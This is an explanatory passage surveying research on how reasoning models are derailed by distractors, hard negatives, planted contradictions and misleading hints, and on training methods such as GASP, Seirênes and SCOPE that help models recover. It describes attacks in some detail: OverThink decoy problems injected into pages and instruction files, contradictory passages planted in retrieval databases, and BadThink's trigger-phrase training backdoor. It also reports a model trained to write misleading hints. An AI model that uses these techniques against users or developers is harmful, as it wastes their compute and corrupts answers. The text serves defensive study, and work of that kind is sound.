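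None of the 18 models was a reasoning model, and the researchers did not test documents written like a chain of thought. Such documents might be harder for the defence to handle, since they already contain what looks like a careful comparison of sources. The defence also makes the model list the passages it rates as reliable. If AdversarialCoT's attacker could read that list, it could check after each round whether the planted document was on it.

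## Irrelevant and near-miss passages that overwhelm reasoning (2025 to 2026)

A document can do harm without arguing for a false claim. In the egg problem, a retriever might fetch a true report that the farmer broke two eggs last week. The model may include those two eggs in its calculation and get the answer wrong. It may also answer correctly, but only after a long process that uses a lot of computation to work out which report applies.

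Researchers use "distractor" for material that doesn't help answer the question, and "hard negative" for a distractor that looks relevant, like last week's egg report. In 2023, Shi and colleagues added single-sentence distractors to arithmetic problems, but retrieval systems now add whole documents. *LLM-Oriented Information Retrieval* (2026) points out that retrievers bring in hard negatives even when the database is clean.

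### Eleven datasets with noise added

*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect on answers. The researchers built NoisyBench from 2,766 questions and tasks in eleven existing datasets, and tested each one under four conditions: no distractor, random documents, random chat histories and a hard negative. The three retrieval datasets already included hard negatives. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the others, and the researchers used a language model to discard any that changed the question or gave away the answer. The table shows Gemini 2.5 Pro's own scores.

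| Dataset | What it tests | No distractor | Random documents | Random chat | Hard negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SealQA | Retrieval | 65.6 | 65.1 | 64.8 | 64.0 |
| MultihopRAG | Retrieval | 84.0 | 81.0 | 82.8 | 33.0 |
| Musique | Retrieval | 87.3 | 85.0 | 84.9 | 37.4 |
| BBEH-Mini | Logic | 70.2 | 66.3 | 58.5 | 35.2 |
| AIME25 | Mathematics | 87.7 | 81.3 | 83.3 | 83.2 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 84.4 | 72.0 | 72.0 | 69.8 |
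| Self-Awareness | Alignment | 97.9 | 85.4 | 76.3 | 92.1 |
| Survival-Instinct | Alignment | 84.4 | 79.3 | 53.7 | 82.5 |
| BBQ | Alignment (social bias) | 94.0 | 90.0 | 84.0 | 60.5 |
| TauBench Retail | Tool use | 74.8 | 70.4 | 40.0 | 25.2 |
| TauBench Airline | Tool use | 52.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 44.0 |
| Average | | 77.8 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 48.0 |

Hard negatives lowered the MultihopRAG score by 51 points and the AIME25 score by less than five. A competition mathematics problem contains everything needed to solve it, so a model can ignore a document on a related topic. A MultihopRAG question requires facts from several documents, and the model has to decide which ones to use. This difference between the tasks can't fully explain the results, because SealQA is also a retrieval task and its score hardly changed.

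The averages make the damage look worse than an ordinary average would. They are harmonic means, which for eleven scores s₁, …, s₁₁ equal

11 / (1/s₁ + … + 1/s₁₁)

and depend heavily on the lowest scores. An ordinary average for Gemini 2.5 Pro falls from 80.2 to 57.0 with hard negatives, a loss of 29% instead of 38%. The study's most quoted figure, a drop of about 80%, belongs to a small Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Most of that drop comes from one tool-use score that fell from 10.2 to 0.8, and the model's ordinary average fell by 45%.

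Another scoring choice can have the opposite effect, making losses look smaller. Outside the tool-use tasks, the researchers counted a question as solved if any of several attempts succeeded, with eight attempts as the default when a dataset did not specify a number. A model that answers correctly 30% of the time would succeed at least once in eight attempts 94% of the time (1 − 0.7⁸). The small loss on AIME25 could therefore correspond to a larger drop in single-attempt accuracy.

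| Model | No distractor | Random documents | Random chat | Hard negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.8 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 48.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.4 | 54.1 | 59.4 | 47.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 72.0 | 61.1 | 54.9 | 50.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.6 | 65.2 | 56.9 | 45.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 58.8 | 49.9 | 49.3 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 58.4 | 45.2 | 46.5 | 32.7 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 32.4 | 11.6 | 23.0 | 6.3 |

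Models that scored higher without distractors did not always score higher with them. GPT-OSS-120B scored almost six points below Gemini 2.5 Pro without distractors but above it with hard negatives. On MultihopRAG, GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-R1 lost less than seven points each, while the other five models fell to 33 or below. Those two models ran on the same hosting service and the others ran elsewhere, so a difference in setup may have contributed to the gap.

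Lee and colleagues also conclude that random text alone can make a model less aligned. They cite drops on BBQ from 94.0 to 60.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 93.0 to 33.7 for DeepSeek-R1, but the lower scores come from the tests with hard negatives. With random documents, the two models scored 90.0 and 87.0.

Giving the models tools made them more sensitive to noise. An agent that could search and use a calculator did better than the model alone on clean questions but worse on noisy ones. Lee and colleagues suggest that the agent relied too heavily on its tools' output and carried early mistakes into later steps.

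### Why a few hard negatives do most of the damage

Lee and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B simple arithmetic questions with irrelevant numbers added, and found that its attention heads gave far more weight to the added text when it answered wrongly. The extra attention may not have caused the errors, since a model that has already gone wrong might also attend more to the added text.

Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, offer an explanation of how distractors compete for attention. They hid one passage containing the answer among enough others to fill 128,000 tokens, and varied the share p of those others that were hard negatives. The rest were either random passages or a meaningless repeated sentence. The attention left for the right passage is

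α(p) = 1 / (1 + (1 − p)a + pb + c)

Here a is the total pull of the distractors if all are weak, b is their total pull if all are hard negatives, and c is the pull of other text, such as the instructions. For the few attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B that find relevant passages, the researchers estimated that b was about 340 times a when the weak distractors were the repeated sentence. Raising the share of hard negatives from zero to 10% then multiplies the distractors' pull by about 35, while raising it from 10% to 100% multiplies it by only another ten.

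Accuracy followed a similar curve. For Qwen2.5-7B on Natural Questions, 58% of the total loss came from the first tenth of hard negatives, compared with 10% if the loss had been spread evenly. Consistent with this, shortening the context by removing hard negatives helped no more than removing random passages until the share of hard negatives was close to zero.

The distracting passages were 100 to 150 tokens long, so a tenth of the context was roughly a hundred of them. These results therefore don't show that an attacker needs only a few. The comparison also starts from unusually clean text, because ordinary search results already contain some hard negatives.

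### Does more reasoning help?

Lee and colleagues found that distractors more similar to the question were associated with longer reasoning and lower accuracy. Longer distractors did not lead to longer reasoning, so the models were probably using the extra tokens to work out whether similar-looking material was relevant. They conclude that more reasoning makes performance worse in noisy contexts, but their evidence does not establish this because they did not vary how long a model could reason on the same question. A confusing distractor could cause both the longer reasoning and the wrong answer.

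*AgentNoiseBench* (2026), a test of tool-using agents, found that reasoning models often treated noise as an important signal and built elaborate arguments to make sense of it. The paper attributes this to noise-free training data. However, *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) found that writing out a chain of thought usually made models' judgements about cause and effect more stable when the context changed. Gemini 2.5 Pro's judgements barely changed.

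*Measuring Epistemic Resilience of LLMs Under Misleading Medical Context* (2026) provides the most direct comparison of reasoning effort within the same models, though it tested false medical premises rather than distractors. Going from no reasoning to medium effort reduced the success rate of the misleading text from 39.6% to 36.1% for GPT-5.4, but raised it from 37.5% to 54.0% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Gemini's accuracy on clean questions also rose, from 71.0% to 77.6%. The effect of extra reasoning seems to depend on the model.

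### Smaller losses in later tests

In *MUDDLE*, Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 270 questions about long reports, manuals and papers. They added two or four complete documents on the same topic, after checking that none contained the answer. For comparison, they added random documents of similar length. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly.

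| Model | Source only | 2 hard negatives | 2 random | 4 hard negatives | 4 random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 76.3 | 73.7 | 76.7 | 70.7 | 74.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 73.3 | 71.1 | 72.2 | 72.6 | 71.1 |
| Grok 4.3 | 74.4 | 73.3 | 72.6 | 68.2 | 70.7 |

No model lost more than about six points. For GPT-5-mini, hard negatives did more harm than random documents of the same length, and the difference was statistically significant when the researchers combined the two sizes. For the other models, random documents sometimes did more harm. These losses are far smaller than those on MultihopRAG, but the tasks also differ, since each MUDDLE question has one source document and the model never has to assemble an answer from several.

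In tests of formal logic, irrelevant rules affect some models much more than others. In *QMFOL* (2026), adding twenty irrelevant rules lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy from 99.65% to 98.78% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 85.94% to 76.56%. Adding 600 tokens of unimportant text instead had little effect, so length was not the main cause. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) found that two small models, Phi-4-reasoning-plus and Qwen3.5-9B, answered everything correctly with 128 irrelevant rules. A 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, also trained to reason, fell to 65% with 64 irrelevant rules.

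Random documents may not be consistently harmful. A 2024 study reported that adding them could raise accuracy by up to 35%. *The Powerless Noise* (2026) reproduced the benefit under the original conditions, but the benefit shrank or disappeared with less restrictive prompts and settings.

### True statements about the wrong year or place

*MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models notice when a true passage doesn't apply to the question. It used 959 multiple-choice questions about facts that depend on a date, a place or which of several namesakes is meant, such as a state's minimum wage on a certain day. For each question, one passage gave a true fact that didn't apply, such as the minimum wage a year later. Another falsely gave that same figure for the date in the question.

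The experiment used six open models and questions they could already answer without any passage. A true but inapplicable passage led the models to the wrong figure 29.3% of the time, and a false one 75.4% of the time. Adding a passage with the right answer cut these rates to 0.9% and 21.0%.

Models often failed to recognise that a passage didn't apply. When asked directly, they recognised only 62.4% of the inapplicable passages in a sample, and even with the ones they recognised, they chose the wrong figure 20.3% of the time when answering the question itself. Telling the models to use only applicable passages, and otherwise to decline to answer, roughly halved the wrong choices, mainly because the models declined more often. The instruction also lowered accuracy, even when the right passage was present. The models had to answer with a single letter and no written reasoning, so a reasoning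 model might do better.

### Rewarding the model for finding the right source

Lee and colleagues address distractors with a training method called Rationale-Aware Reward (RARE). During reinforcement learning, the model gets one reward for a correct answer and another for copying or paraphrasing the helpful part of its context into a marked section of its reasoning. A second model compares that section with a reference. Without the extra reward, a model can receive the full reward by answering from memory or guessing well, even if the distractor still confuses it.

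The table shows average scores with hard negatives. Fine-tuning means training on example answers.

| Model | Untrained | Special prompt | Fine-tuning | Reward for answers only | With RARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 24.6 | 25.0 | 16.7 | 31.5 | 33.4 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 6.3 | 14.4 | 14.7 | 23.4 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 41.6 | 42.2 | 27.5 | 42.3 | 44.4 |

RARE did best for all three models, and the share of reasoning chains that followed a distractor fell during training. But RARE scored only about two points higher than ordinary reinforcement learning, and most of the gain for the two smaller models came from the ordinary reward.

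The baselines are also puzzling, because Qwen3-4B scored 32.7 with hard negatives in the main benchmark but 24.6 as the untrained model in the training experiment. Training with RARE therefore only raised its score to about the benchmark level. With random documents, the paper reports an average of 55.5 for the RARE-trained Qwen3-4B, but the harmonic mean of its eleven scores is 44.7. That would still be higher than the untrained model's 35.7.

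### Could an attacker flood the context?

All of these experiments put the distractors directly into the context, so they show how distractors affect models but don't test whether an attacker could get them there. To flood a retrieval system, an attacker would have to make many passages meet PoisonedRAG's retrieval condition at once.

An attacker who can plant a true but inapplicable passage would often do better to plant a false one. In the MisleadQA tests, a false passage was more than twice as effective as a true but inapplicable one when it was the only evidence, and over twenty times as effective when a passage with the right answer was also present. The one advantage of true passages for an attacker is that a moderator will find nothing false to remove. They might do more harm by pushing the right passage out of the results, but none of these studies tested that.

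### Decoy problems that waste reasoning

Attackers can also make an answer more expensive without changing it. Developers usually pay for each token a model writes, including hidden reasoning, while their users often pay a flat fee or nothing. *OVERTHINK* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack of the same name, in which a web page or file contains a decoy problem unrelated to the user's question. The model works through the decoy and then answers the question correctly, so the user sees nothing wrong.

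A decoy problem can be effective without being difficult. Three early reasoning models used an average of 21,080 tokens on a Sudoku puzzle but 8,923 on problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Kumar and colleagues think that long tasks with many small, checkable steps cause the most backtracking. For most tests of their OverThink attack, they used Markov decision processes, in which the solver repeatedly updates the value of several possible situations. OverThink is a form of prompt injection because its decoy, unlike an ordinary distractor, comes with text that gives the model a reason to solve it while leaving little trace in the answer.

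The table gives the average number of reasoning tokens per question and the accuracy on FreshQA, a set of factual questions. SQuAD consists of questions about short Wikipedia passages.

| Model | FreshQA tokens, clean | FreshQA tokens, attacked | FreshQA accuracy, clean (%) | FreshQA accuracy, attacked (%) | SQuAD tokens, clean | SQuAD tokens, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 570 | 7,150 | 91 | 95 | 160 | 7,440 |
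| DeepSeek-R1 | 550 | 3,190 | 89 | 87 | 220 | 4,450 |
| GPT-5 | 560 | 3,610 | 84 | 80 | 150 | 2,940 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 450 | 5,820 | 76 | 72 | 160 | 6,120 |
| Claude 3.7 | 340 | 1,710 | 78 | 83 | 140 | 2,870 |

The largest increase was 46-fold, for o1 on SQuAD's simple questions. Such multiples depend heavily on how easy the original question was. The decoy added between 6,300 and 7,300 tokens to o1's reasoning on every set of questions, which is only a sixfold increase for a murder mystery that already takes 1,300 tokens.

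Accuracy held up less well on the murder mysteries, falling by 2 to 14 points for eight of the nine models tested. With about 50 mysteries, a fall of that size in one model could be chance, but falls in eight of the nine suggest that the decoy sometimes interferes with difficult reasoning.

Newer models were not more resistant. Under attack, Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, used about 3,900 reasoning tokens per question, which cost about 20 cents at the paper's price of $50 per million tokens. Claude 3.7 used 1,710. Decoys in an instruction file also affected coding agents, raising reasoning tokens 12.7-fold in OpenCode, 4.3-fold in Codex and 2.8-fold in Claude Code. The finished programs still passed all their tests.

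Kumar and colleagues tried three commercial and open-source detectors, and none flagged the attack. Paraphrasing the retrieved text worked better, reducing reasoning to half its normal length for general-purpose decoys and to 1.5 times normal for decoys tailored to the page's subject. Filtering the text with another model removed the tailored decoys but also information needed for the answer, and accuracy fell to 30%, from 60% without an attack. All the accuracy figures in this test are multiples of ten, so it probably used very few questions.

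It might be safer to set a reasoning budget from the user's question alone, which the attacker can't change. Kumar and colleagues suggest this but did not test it. A budget limits how much the model reasons, but if the decoy uses up the budget, the user may get no answer.

### Contradictions planted in the database

OverThink added decoys to text that the model was certain to read, while *CODE* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) planted them in a database, where a retriever had to find them. Each planted passage gives several conflicting figures and a plausible reason for each, such as a different way of counting. It also states that most of the statements are true, which is impossible because the figures conflict. In the egg problem, a passage might give three different counts of broken eggs and say that two are correct. A model that tries to reconcile the counts will keep rechecking them.

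The attack uses one passage per question. A language model writes the contradiction, then rewrites the rest of the passage in various styles and keeps the version that makes the target model reason longest. The tests used 200 questions with numerical answers from HotpotQA and another 200 from Musique, and the retriever fetched the planted passage every time. The table shows the HotpotQA results.

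| Model | Tokens, clean | Tokens, attacked | Increase | Accuracy, clean (%) | Accuracy, attacked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 383 | 7,996 | 20.8× | 50 | 75 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1,549 | 10,721 | 6.9× | 57 | 72 |
| Qwen-Plus | 2,252 | 55,665 | 24.7× | 54 | 78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 941 | 9,795 | 10.4× | 50 | 62 |
| GPT-5.1 | 447 | 3,376 | 7.5× | 72 | 81 |

On Musique, the increases ranged from 5.3-fold to 21.6-fold. The contradiction caused most of the extra reasoning, and the style changes usually added less.

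Accuracy rose under attack because one of the conflicting figures in the planted passage is the correct answer, so the passage helps the model as well as delaying it. A passage without the correct figure might well lower accuracy, so the results don't show that contradictions leave it unharmed. To include that figure, the attacker also has to know the answer to each target question.

The researchers tried three prompts meant to shorten reasoning, and a TrustRAG-style filter for retrieved passages. The table shows reasoning tokens as a multiple of the number used with clean context.

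| Model | No defence | "Be concise" | Five words per step | Stated token budget | Passage filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20.8 | 8.6 | 8.5 | 14.6 | 5.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 6.9 | 4.5 | 4.4 | 5.6 | 4.0 |
| Qwen-Plus | 24.7 | 3.3 | 2.9 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 7.8 | 8.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 7.5 | 3.4 | 3.9 | 2.1 | 4.1 |

Every defence reduced the amount of reasoning, and for Qwen-Plus even the simplest removed most of the increase. But every model still did at least twice its normal amount of reasoning. The token budget was only a request in the prompt, so the model could exceed it.

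### Overthinking trained into a model

An attacker with access to training data can produce the same effect without planting any documents. In *BadThink*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) added a trigger phrase and very long, repetitive reasoning to some of a model's training examples but kept the correct answers. The trigger then made reasoning on MATH-500 up to 17.6 times as long. A 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy did not change, but a 1.5-billion-parameter model lost much of its accuracy, so users of small models might notice the attack from wrong answers. On the 14-billion-parameter model, the attack at least doubled the normal length of reasoning in 94% of runs, compared with 20% for an OverThink decoy. Filtering retrieved passages would not stop it, because the backdoor is in the model's weights.

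## Training models to recover from a polluted context (2026)

BadThink trained a model to waste its reasoning, but in 2026 several groups trained models to recover from misleading text. Ordinary reinforcement learning can help models recover, but Li and Goyal had found that it doesn't guarantee they will.

### What ordinary training leaves out

Developers train most reasoning models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts a problem, and a checker compares its final answer a with the correct answer a*. Training maximises

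J(θ) = E[1(a = a*)]

where θ stands for the model's parameters, E is the average over many attempts, and 1(…) equals 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Every attempt starts from a clean question, and everything after the question is the model's own work. The model may learn to correct slips it makes along the way, but it never has to continue from a false step that someone else wrote. Nothing in the reward teaches it when to distrust the text it has been given. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* describes the checking and revising that such models do as a by-product of rewarding right answers.

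Making models larger doesn't seem to help them resist a polluted context. *When Context Misleads* (2026) tested Qwen3 base models, which have not had this kind of training. The larger models learned better from examples in the prompt but were generally worse at resisting misleading ones.

### How GASP works

GASP (Guided Adversarial Self-Play), published in February 2026, adds false steps during training. The researchers took 7,500 problems from the MATH training set and kept only those the model solved in all four attempts. If the model later fails on one of these problems, the false step is the likely cause.

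For each problem, the model first writes a correct chain of thought. The software cuts the chain at the very start or after 25%, 50% or 75% of its length, and takes out roughly the next tenth. The same model, now prompted to act as a "polluter", rewrites the missing passage in the same style but makes at least one mathematical statement false. In the egg problem, 10 − 1 = 9 might become 10 − 1 = 8. The model then goes back to its normal role, which the researchers call the agent, and continues from

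s = (question, opening of the correct chain, corrupted passage)

The agent gets no warning that its context is polluted. It receives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, and the polluter receives 1 minus the agent's reward. Training alternates between the two roles, with five updates for each. The roles share parameters, so one model learns both to write more misleading passages and to recover from them.

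### When every attempt fails

GASP uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning. The model makes G attempts from the same context, and the software compares each attempt's reward R_i with those of the whole group:

A_i = (R_i − mean(R)) / (std(R) + ε)

A_i is the attempt's advantage, std is the standard deviation, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If one attempt in eight succeeds, its advantage is about 2.65 and each failure has an advantage of about −0.38. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

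If the model recovers with probability p, the chance that a group of G attempts contains no success is (1 − p)^G. With a 2% chance of recovery and eight attempts, that is 85%. GASP used groups of 64, which would reduce it to 27% but require eight times as many attempts. A group with a single success still gives a noisy training signal, because training reinforces every step in that attempt, including those unrelated to the recovery.

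The problem may have been milder in practice than this example suggests. Before training, even the weakest of the four models recovered 12.4% of the time on school arithmetic. At that rate, only about one in 5,000 groups of 64 would contain no success. However, the training problems from MATH are harder, and recovery rates vary between problems, so groups with no success were probably more common.

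### Learning from its own repairs

To make early successes more common, GASP shows the model the original passage and the corrupted one together and asks for a short correction. It then trains the model to write that correction when it can see only the corrupted passage. The agent's full objective is

J = J_GRPO + λ J_guide

where J_guide rises as the correction becomes more likely. The weight λ is 0.07 for the three smaller models and 0.04 for the largest, and it shrinks to zero towards the end of training.

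A stronger model could write the corrections instead, so the researchers also tried GPT-5. Its corrections were less probable, from the trained model's point of view, than the model's own. According to the researchers' analysis, one small training step on a correction w improves the agent's success by about

ΔJ ≈ η ω × π(w | s) × Q × ‖∇ log π(w | s)‖²

Here η and ω set the size of the step, π(w | s) is the probability that the model writes the correction w in the polluted context s, and Q is the probability that it then answers correctly. The last factor measures how strongly the log-probability of w responds to changes in the parameters.

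Suppose a training step makes a model 50% more likely to write a correction. If the model wrote one in 2% of attempts before, it will now do so in 3% and recover more often. If it wrote one only once in a million attempts, the step makes no noticeable difference.

This comparison assumes that the last factor is about the same for both kinds of correction. That is doubtful, because improbable text tends to produce larger gradients, as the researchers suggest elsewhere in the paper. The experimental results are better evidence for using the model's own corrections.

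### Results on school arithmetic

The main test used GSM8K problems that each model solved in all four attempts. GPT-5, which the models had not trained against, wrote the corrupted passages. The table shows how often the models still reached the right answer, and their accuracy on ordinary GSM8K problems.

| Model | Recovery, untrained (%) | Recovery, no repairs (%) | Recovery, GPT-5's repairs (%) | Recovery, GASP (%) | Clean accuracy, untrained (%) | Clean accuracy, GASP (%) |
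|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-1.5B | 12.4 | 34.4 | 52.7 | 95.6 | 58.7 | 70.3 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 14.3 | 36.7 | 56.0 | 98.6 | 67.9 | 72.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 13.8 | 40.5 | 61.4 | 98.2 | 77.2 | 82.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.7 | 44.4 | 66.9 | 98.7 | 84.9 | 93.7 |

Training the model on its own repairs beat training it on GPT-5's by 32 to 43 points. Training on GPT-5's repairs also changed the model's internal activations more and lowered its accuracy more on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions.

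Clean accuracy rose by 4.5 to 11.6 points. The comparison doesn't include a model that had the same amount of ordinary RLVR, so some of the gain might have come from extra practice at mathematics.

On all GSM8K problems, including those the models could not solve reliably, models trained with GASP recovered 78.5% to 85.7% of the time. Models trained against a polluter that never improved recovered 23% to 40% of the time, but those trained against GPT-5, which also did not learn during training, recovered 74% to 83% of the time. The quality of the corrupted passages therefore seems to matter more than whether the polluter adapts.

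The trained models were still poor at fixing their own mistakes. When shown their own wrong solutions to GSM8K problems, they corrected between 6.1% and 10.7% of them, up from between 0.2% and 4.2% before training. This test is closer to the situation that causes contextual drag, and it is also harder because the models had already failed to solve these problems.

In a separate test with reworded GSM8K questions, untrained DeepScaleR-1.5B scored 39.2% on the full set but only 25.6% on questions it normally solved every time. This baseline is odd because the model should have done better on the questions it found easy. The gains on that test may therefore be overstated.

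GASP's main weakness is its narrow evidence. The largest model had 8 billion parameters, and both training and the recovery test used the same kind of pollution, a short false passage in the model's own working. The best recovery scores also come only from problems the model could already solve reliably, so they are weak evidence of how well it recovers on problems at the edge of its ability.

### Two tests of recovery

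Li and Goyal tested the same two 1.5-billion-parameter models and got much higher starting scores than GASP. R1-Qwen-1.5B recovered from detours into unrelated questions 38.6% of the time and DeepScaleR-1.5B 52.9%, on problems chosen separately for each model. In GASP's test, the models recovered 12.4% and 14.3% of the time, respectively.

A model could do well on one of these tests and badly on the other, because they require different skills. A model diverted to another problem can recover by noticing the change of subject and returning to its question. GASP's false step is about the right problem and looks like the model's own work, so the model has to recalculate something to find the error.

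The problems also differ, in a way that should make recovery easier in GASP's test. Li and Goyal used mostly competition mathematics and required only one correct solution before the detour, while GASP used school arithmetic and required four. Reply length may also have mattered, since Li and Goyal allowed up to 32,000 tokens, whereas GASP capped replies at 1,024 during training. If the GASP test used a similar cap, a model that detected the error late could have run out of tokens before fixing it.

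GASP's starting scores also look low beside Jia and Mu's results, in which changing a number in a GSM8K solution rarely led Gemma-2-9B to a wrong answer. GPT-5's passages were probably more misleading than a single changed number, but models aren't always so easily misled on school arithmetic. It would help to test the GASP-trained models on Li and Goyal's detours, since a 96% score on one test doesn't predict the score on the other.

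### Misleading hints that change during training

Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Seirênes*, also had a model compete against itself, but they put the misleading text next to the question instead of inside the chain of thought. For each problem, the model makes eight attempts with no hint. It then writes two misleading hints and makes eight attempts with each of them. The reward for writing hint h for question q is

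R = p(q) − p(q, h)

where p(q) is the share of attempts that succeed without the hint and p(q, h) is the share that succeed with it. If the model solves the problem in seven attempts out of eight without the hint and three out of eight with it, the hint earns 0.5. If the model solves the problem only once in eight attempts to begin with, no hint can earn more than 0.125. This steers the hint-writing role towards problems the model can solve but might be talked out of. The model also learns from its attempts at the problem, both with and without hints.

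The main aim was to improve performance on clean mathematics questions. The table gives average accuracy on seven sets of mathematics problems without hints. The middle column shows results for the best ordinary reinforcement learning method with the same training budget.

| Model | Untrained (%) | Ordinary reinforcement learning (%) | Seirênes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.8 | 17.4 | 22.9 |
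| Qwen3-4B | 47.8 | 53.7 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | 56.7 | 60.1 | 63.9 |

Ordinary training accounted for a large part of the improvement, but the hints added another four to six points. GASP's clean-accuracy results lack this comparison.

Hints written before training began helped less, even when Gemini 3 Flash wrote them. Zhang and colleagues counted the training steps in which hints lowered the model's success rate by more than five points. The share of such steps fell from 3.9% in the first half of training to 1.0% in the second with Gemini's fixed hints, but rose from 18.4% to 20.4% with hints that the model kept rewriting. The model seems to have learned to get past the fixed hints, after which training with them had little further benefit.

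Training also reduced the harm from some other kinds of pollution, but not all. When Gemini 3 Flash added distracting text to multiple-choice questions, the trained Qwen3-4B lost 4.9 points on MMLU, while the untrained model lost 9.4. On a set of science questions, the losses were 16.2 and 19.0 points. Training did not help on arithmetic problems with irrelevant sentences, a kind of test Shi and colleagues introduced in 2023. The trained model lost 3.1 points and the untrained one 3.0.

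The training also produces a model that is good at misleading other models. Hints from the trained 4-billion-parameter model lowered Gemini 3 Flash's average accuracy from 78.4% to 73.2% and GPT-5.1's from 39.6% to 35.7%. The hints typically began with a valid step and then made an unjustified leap. Without a comparison using harmless text of the same length, we can't tell how much of the drop came from the false reasoning. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the risk of misuse and suggest controlled release.

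### Learning from the same question asked all at once

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied pollution that occurs without an attacker in *Same Evidence, Different Answers*. A user may reveal a problem over several messages, and the model may guess before it has all the facts. In the egg problem, the user might first ask what the farmer earned, then say that there were ten eggs at 3 dollars each, and then mention the broken one. A model that answered 30 dollars after the second message may keep that answer after the third.

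Their method, canonical-context on-policy distillation, uses two copies of the same model. The student, which the researchers train, sees the whole conversation c_conv, including its own early guesses. The teacher, which stays fixed, sees only the complete question c_full in a single message. The student writes a final answer y, and at each of its T tokens both copies give their probabilities for the next token. Training reduces the average difference between them:

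L = (1/T) Σ_t D_KL(p_student(· | c_conv, y_<t) ‖ p_teacher(· | c_full, y_<t))

D_KL is the same measure of difference that InertiaGuard uses, and y_<t is the part of the answer written so far. The teacher's input includes the broken egg from the start, so if the student starts to write 30, the teacher gives that number a low probability and the student learns to avoid it. The method doesn't require the right answer, so it can't correct mistakes that the model would also make with the complete question.

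Lin and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 6,000 arithmetic conversations. Its accuracy rose from 65.9% to 82.5% on arithmetic problems split across several messages, and stayed at 90.2% on problems given all at once. Its average score across six kinds of task, including programming and database queries, rose from 41.7 to 55.1. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the multi-message arithmetic score to 74.8% but left the overall average almost unchanged.

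A much simpler fix worked nearly as well as training on arithmetic. Replacing the untrained model's earlier replies with neutral acknowledgements of the same length raised its accuracy to 80.6%. This fits Huang and colleagues' finding that models often do as well or better without the full text of their own replies. But deleting all earlier replies also removes any useful work in them, which the trained model can still read.

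### A planted answer that is nearly right

Lin and colleagues also tested deliberate pollution on 103 arithmetic problems. They gave the model the complete question and a wrong answer, usually the right one plus 1. In one version, the wrong answer appeared in an earlier reply that looked like the model's own, and in the other, it appeared as a hint in the user's message. They drew ten responses to each problem.

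| Context | Untrained (%) | Trained (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete question only | 90.2 | 90.2 |
| Wrong answer in an earlier reply | 33.0 | 89.3 |
| Wrong answer in the user's message | 63.1 | 88.3 |

Training almost eliminated the effect of the planted answer, although none of it was designed for this test. The untrained model's score of 33.0% may overstate its weakness. In that version, the user's last message only asked for the final answer, which a model could reasonably interpret as a request to repeat the answer it appeared to have just worked out. The two polluted versions also differ in wording and layout, so their scores don't show that the model relies more on its own replies than on what the user says.

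The planted text contained an answer but no reasoning, so a model can reject it by solving the problem again from the question, without finding an error in any steps. The test therefore provides little evidence about altered chains of thought like those Cui and colleagues used, in which a false result comes with pages of convincing steps.

### Do trained models still use good context?

A model could pass all of these tests by ignoring everything except the question. Such a model would be useless for retrieval, where the answer is often in the added text, and for continuing correct work that someone else started. Cheng and colleagues had already seen a similar problem when they trained GPT-OSS-20B to reject wrong drafts and the model lost most of the benefit of correct ones.

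The most direct evidence comes from Sun, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*. They wrote four versions of each of 1,000 questions. One had no added context, and the others had context that pointed to a wrong answer, supported the right answer, or was irrelevant. The table shows the accuracy of three commercial models.

| Model | No context (%) | Misleading (%) | Correct (%) | Irrelevant (%) |
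|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 1.8 | 93.3 | 56.7 | 98.1 | 93.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.9 | 84.5 | 98.8 | 96.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 96.0 | 86.1 | 98.5 | 96.1 |

Sun and colleagues then trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, on pairs of responses in which one reached the right answer and the other followed the misleading context. Training with only misleading contexts made Llama somewhat better at resisting them, but its accuracy with correct context fell sharply. Their method, SCOPE, used the same pairs equally often with all four kinds of context. SCOPE reduced the share of correct answers that misleading context turned wrong from 35.0% to 16.3% for Qwen and from 31.5% to 20.6% for Llama. Neither model lost accuracy in the other three conditions.

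The researchers also fine-tuned models on the right responses alone, using the same even mix of four kinds of context. These models became less accurate with clean or correct context, so the even mix was not enough by itself. The contrast between good and bad responses apparently mattered too.

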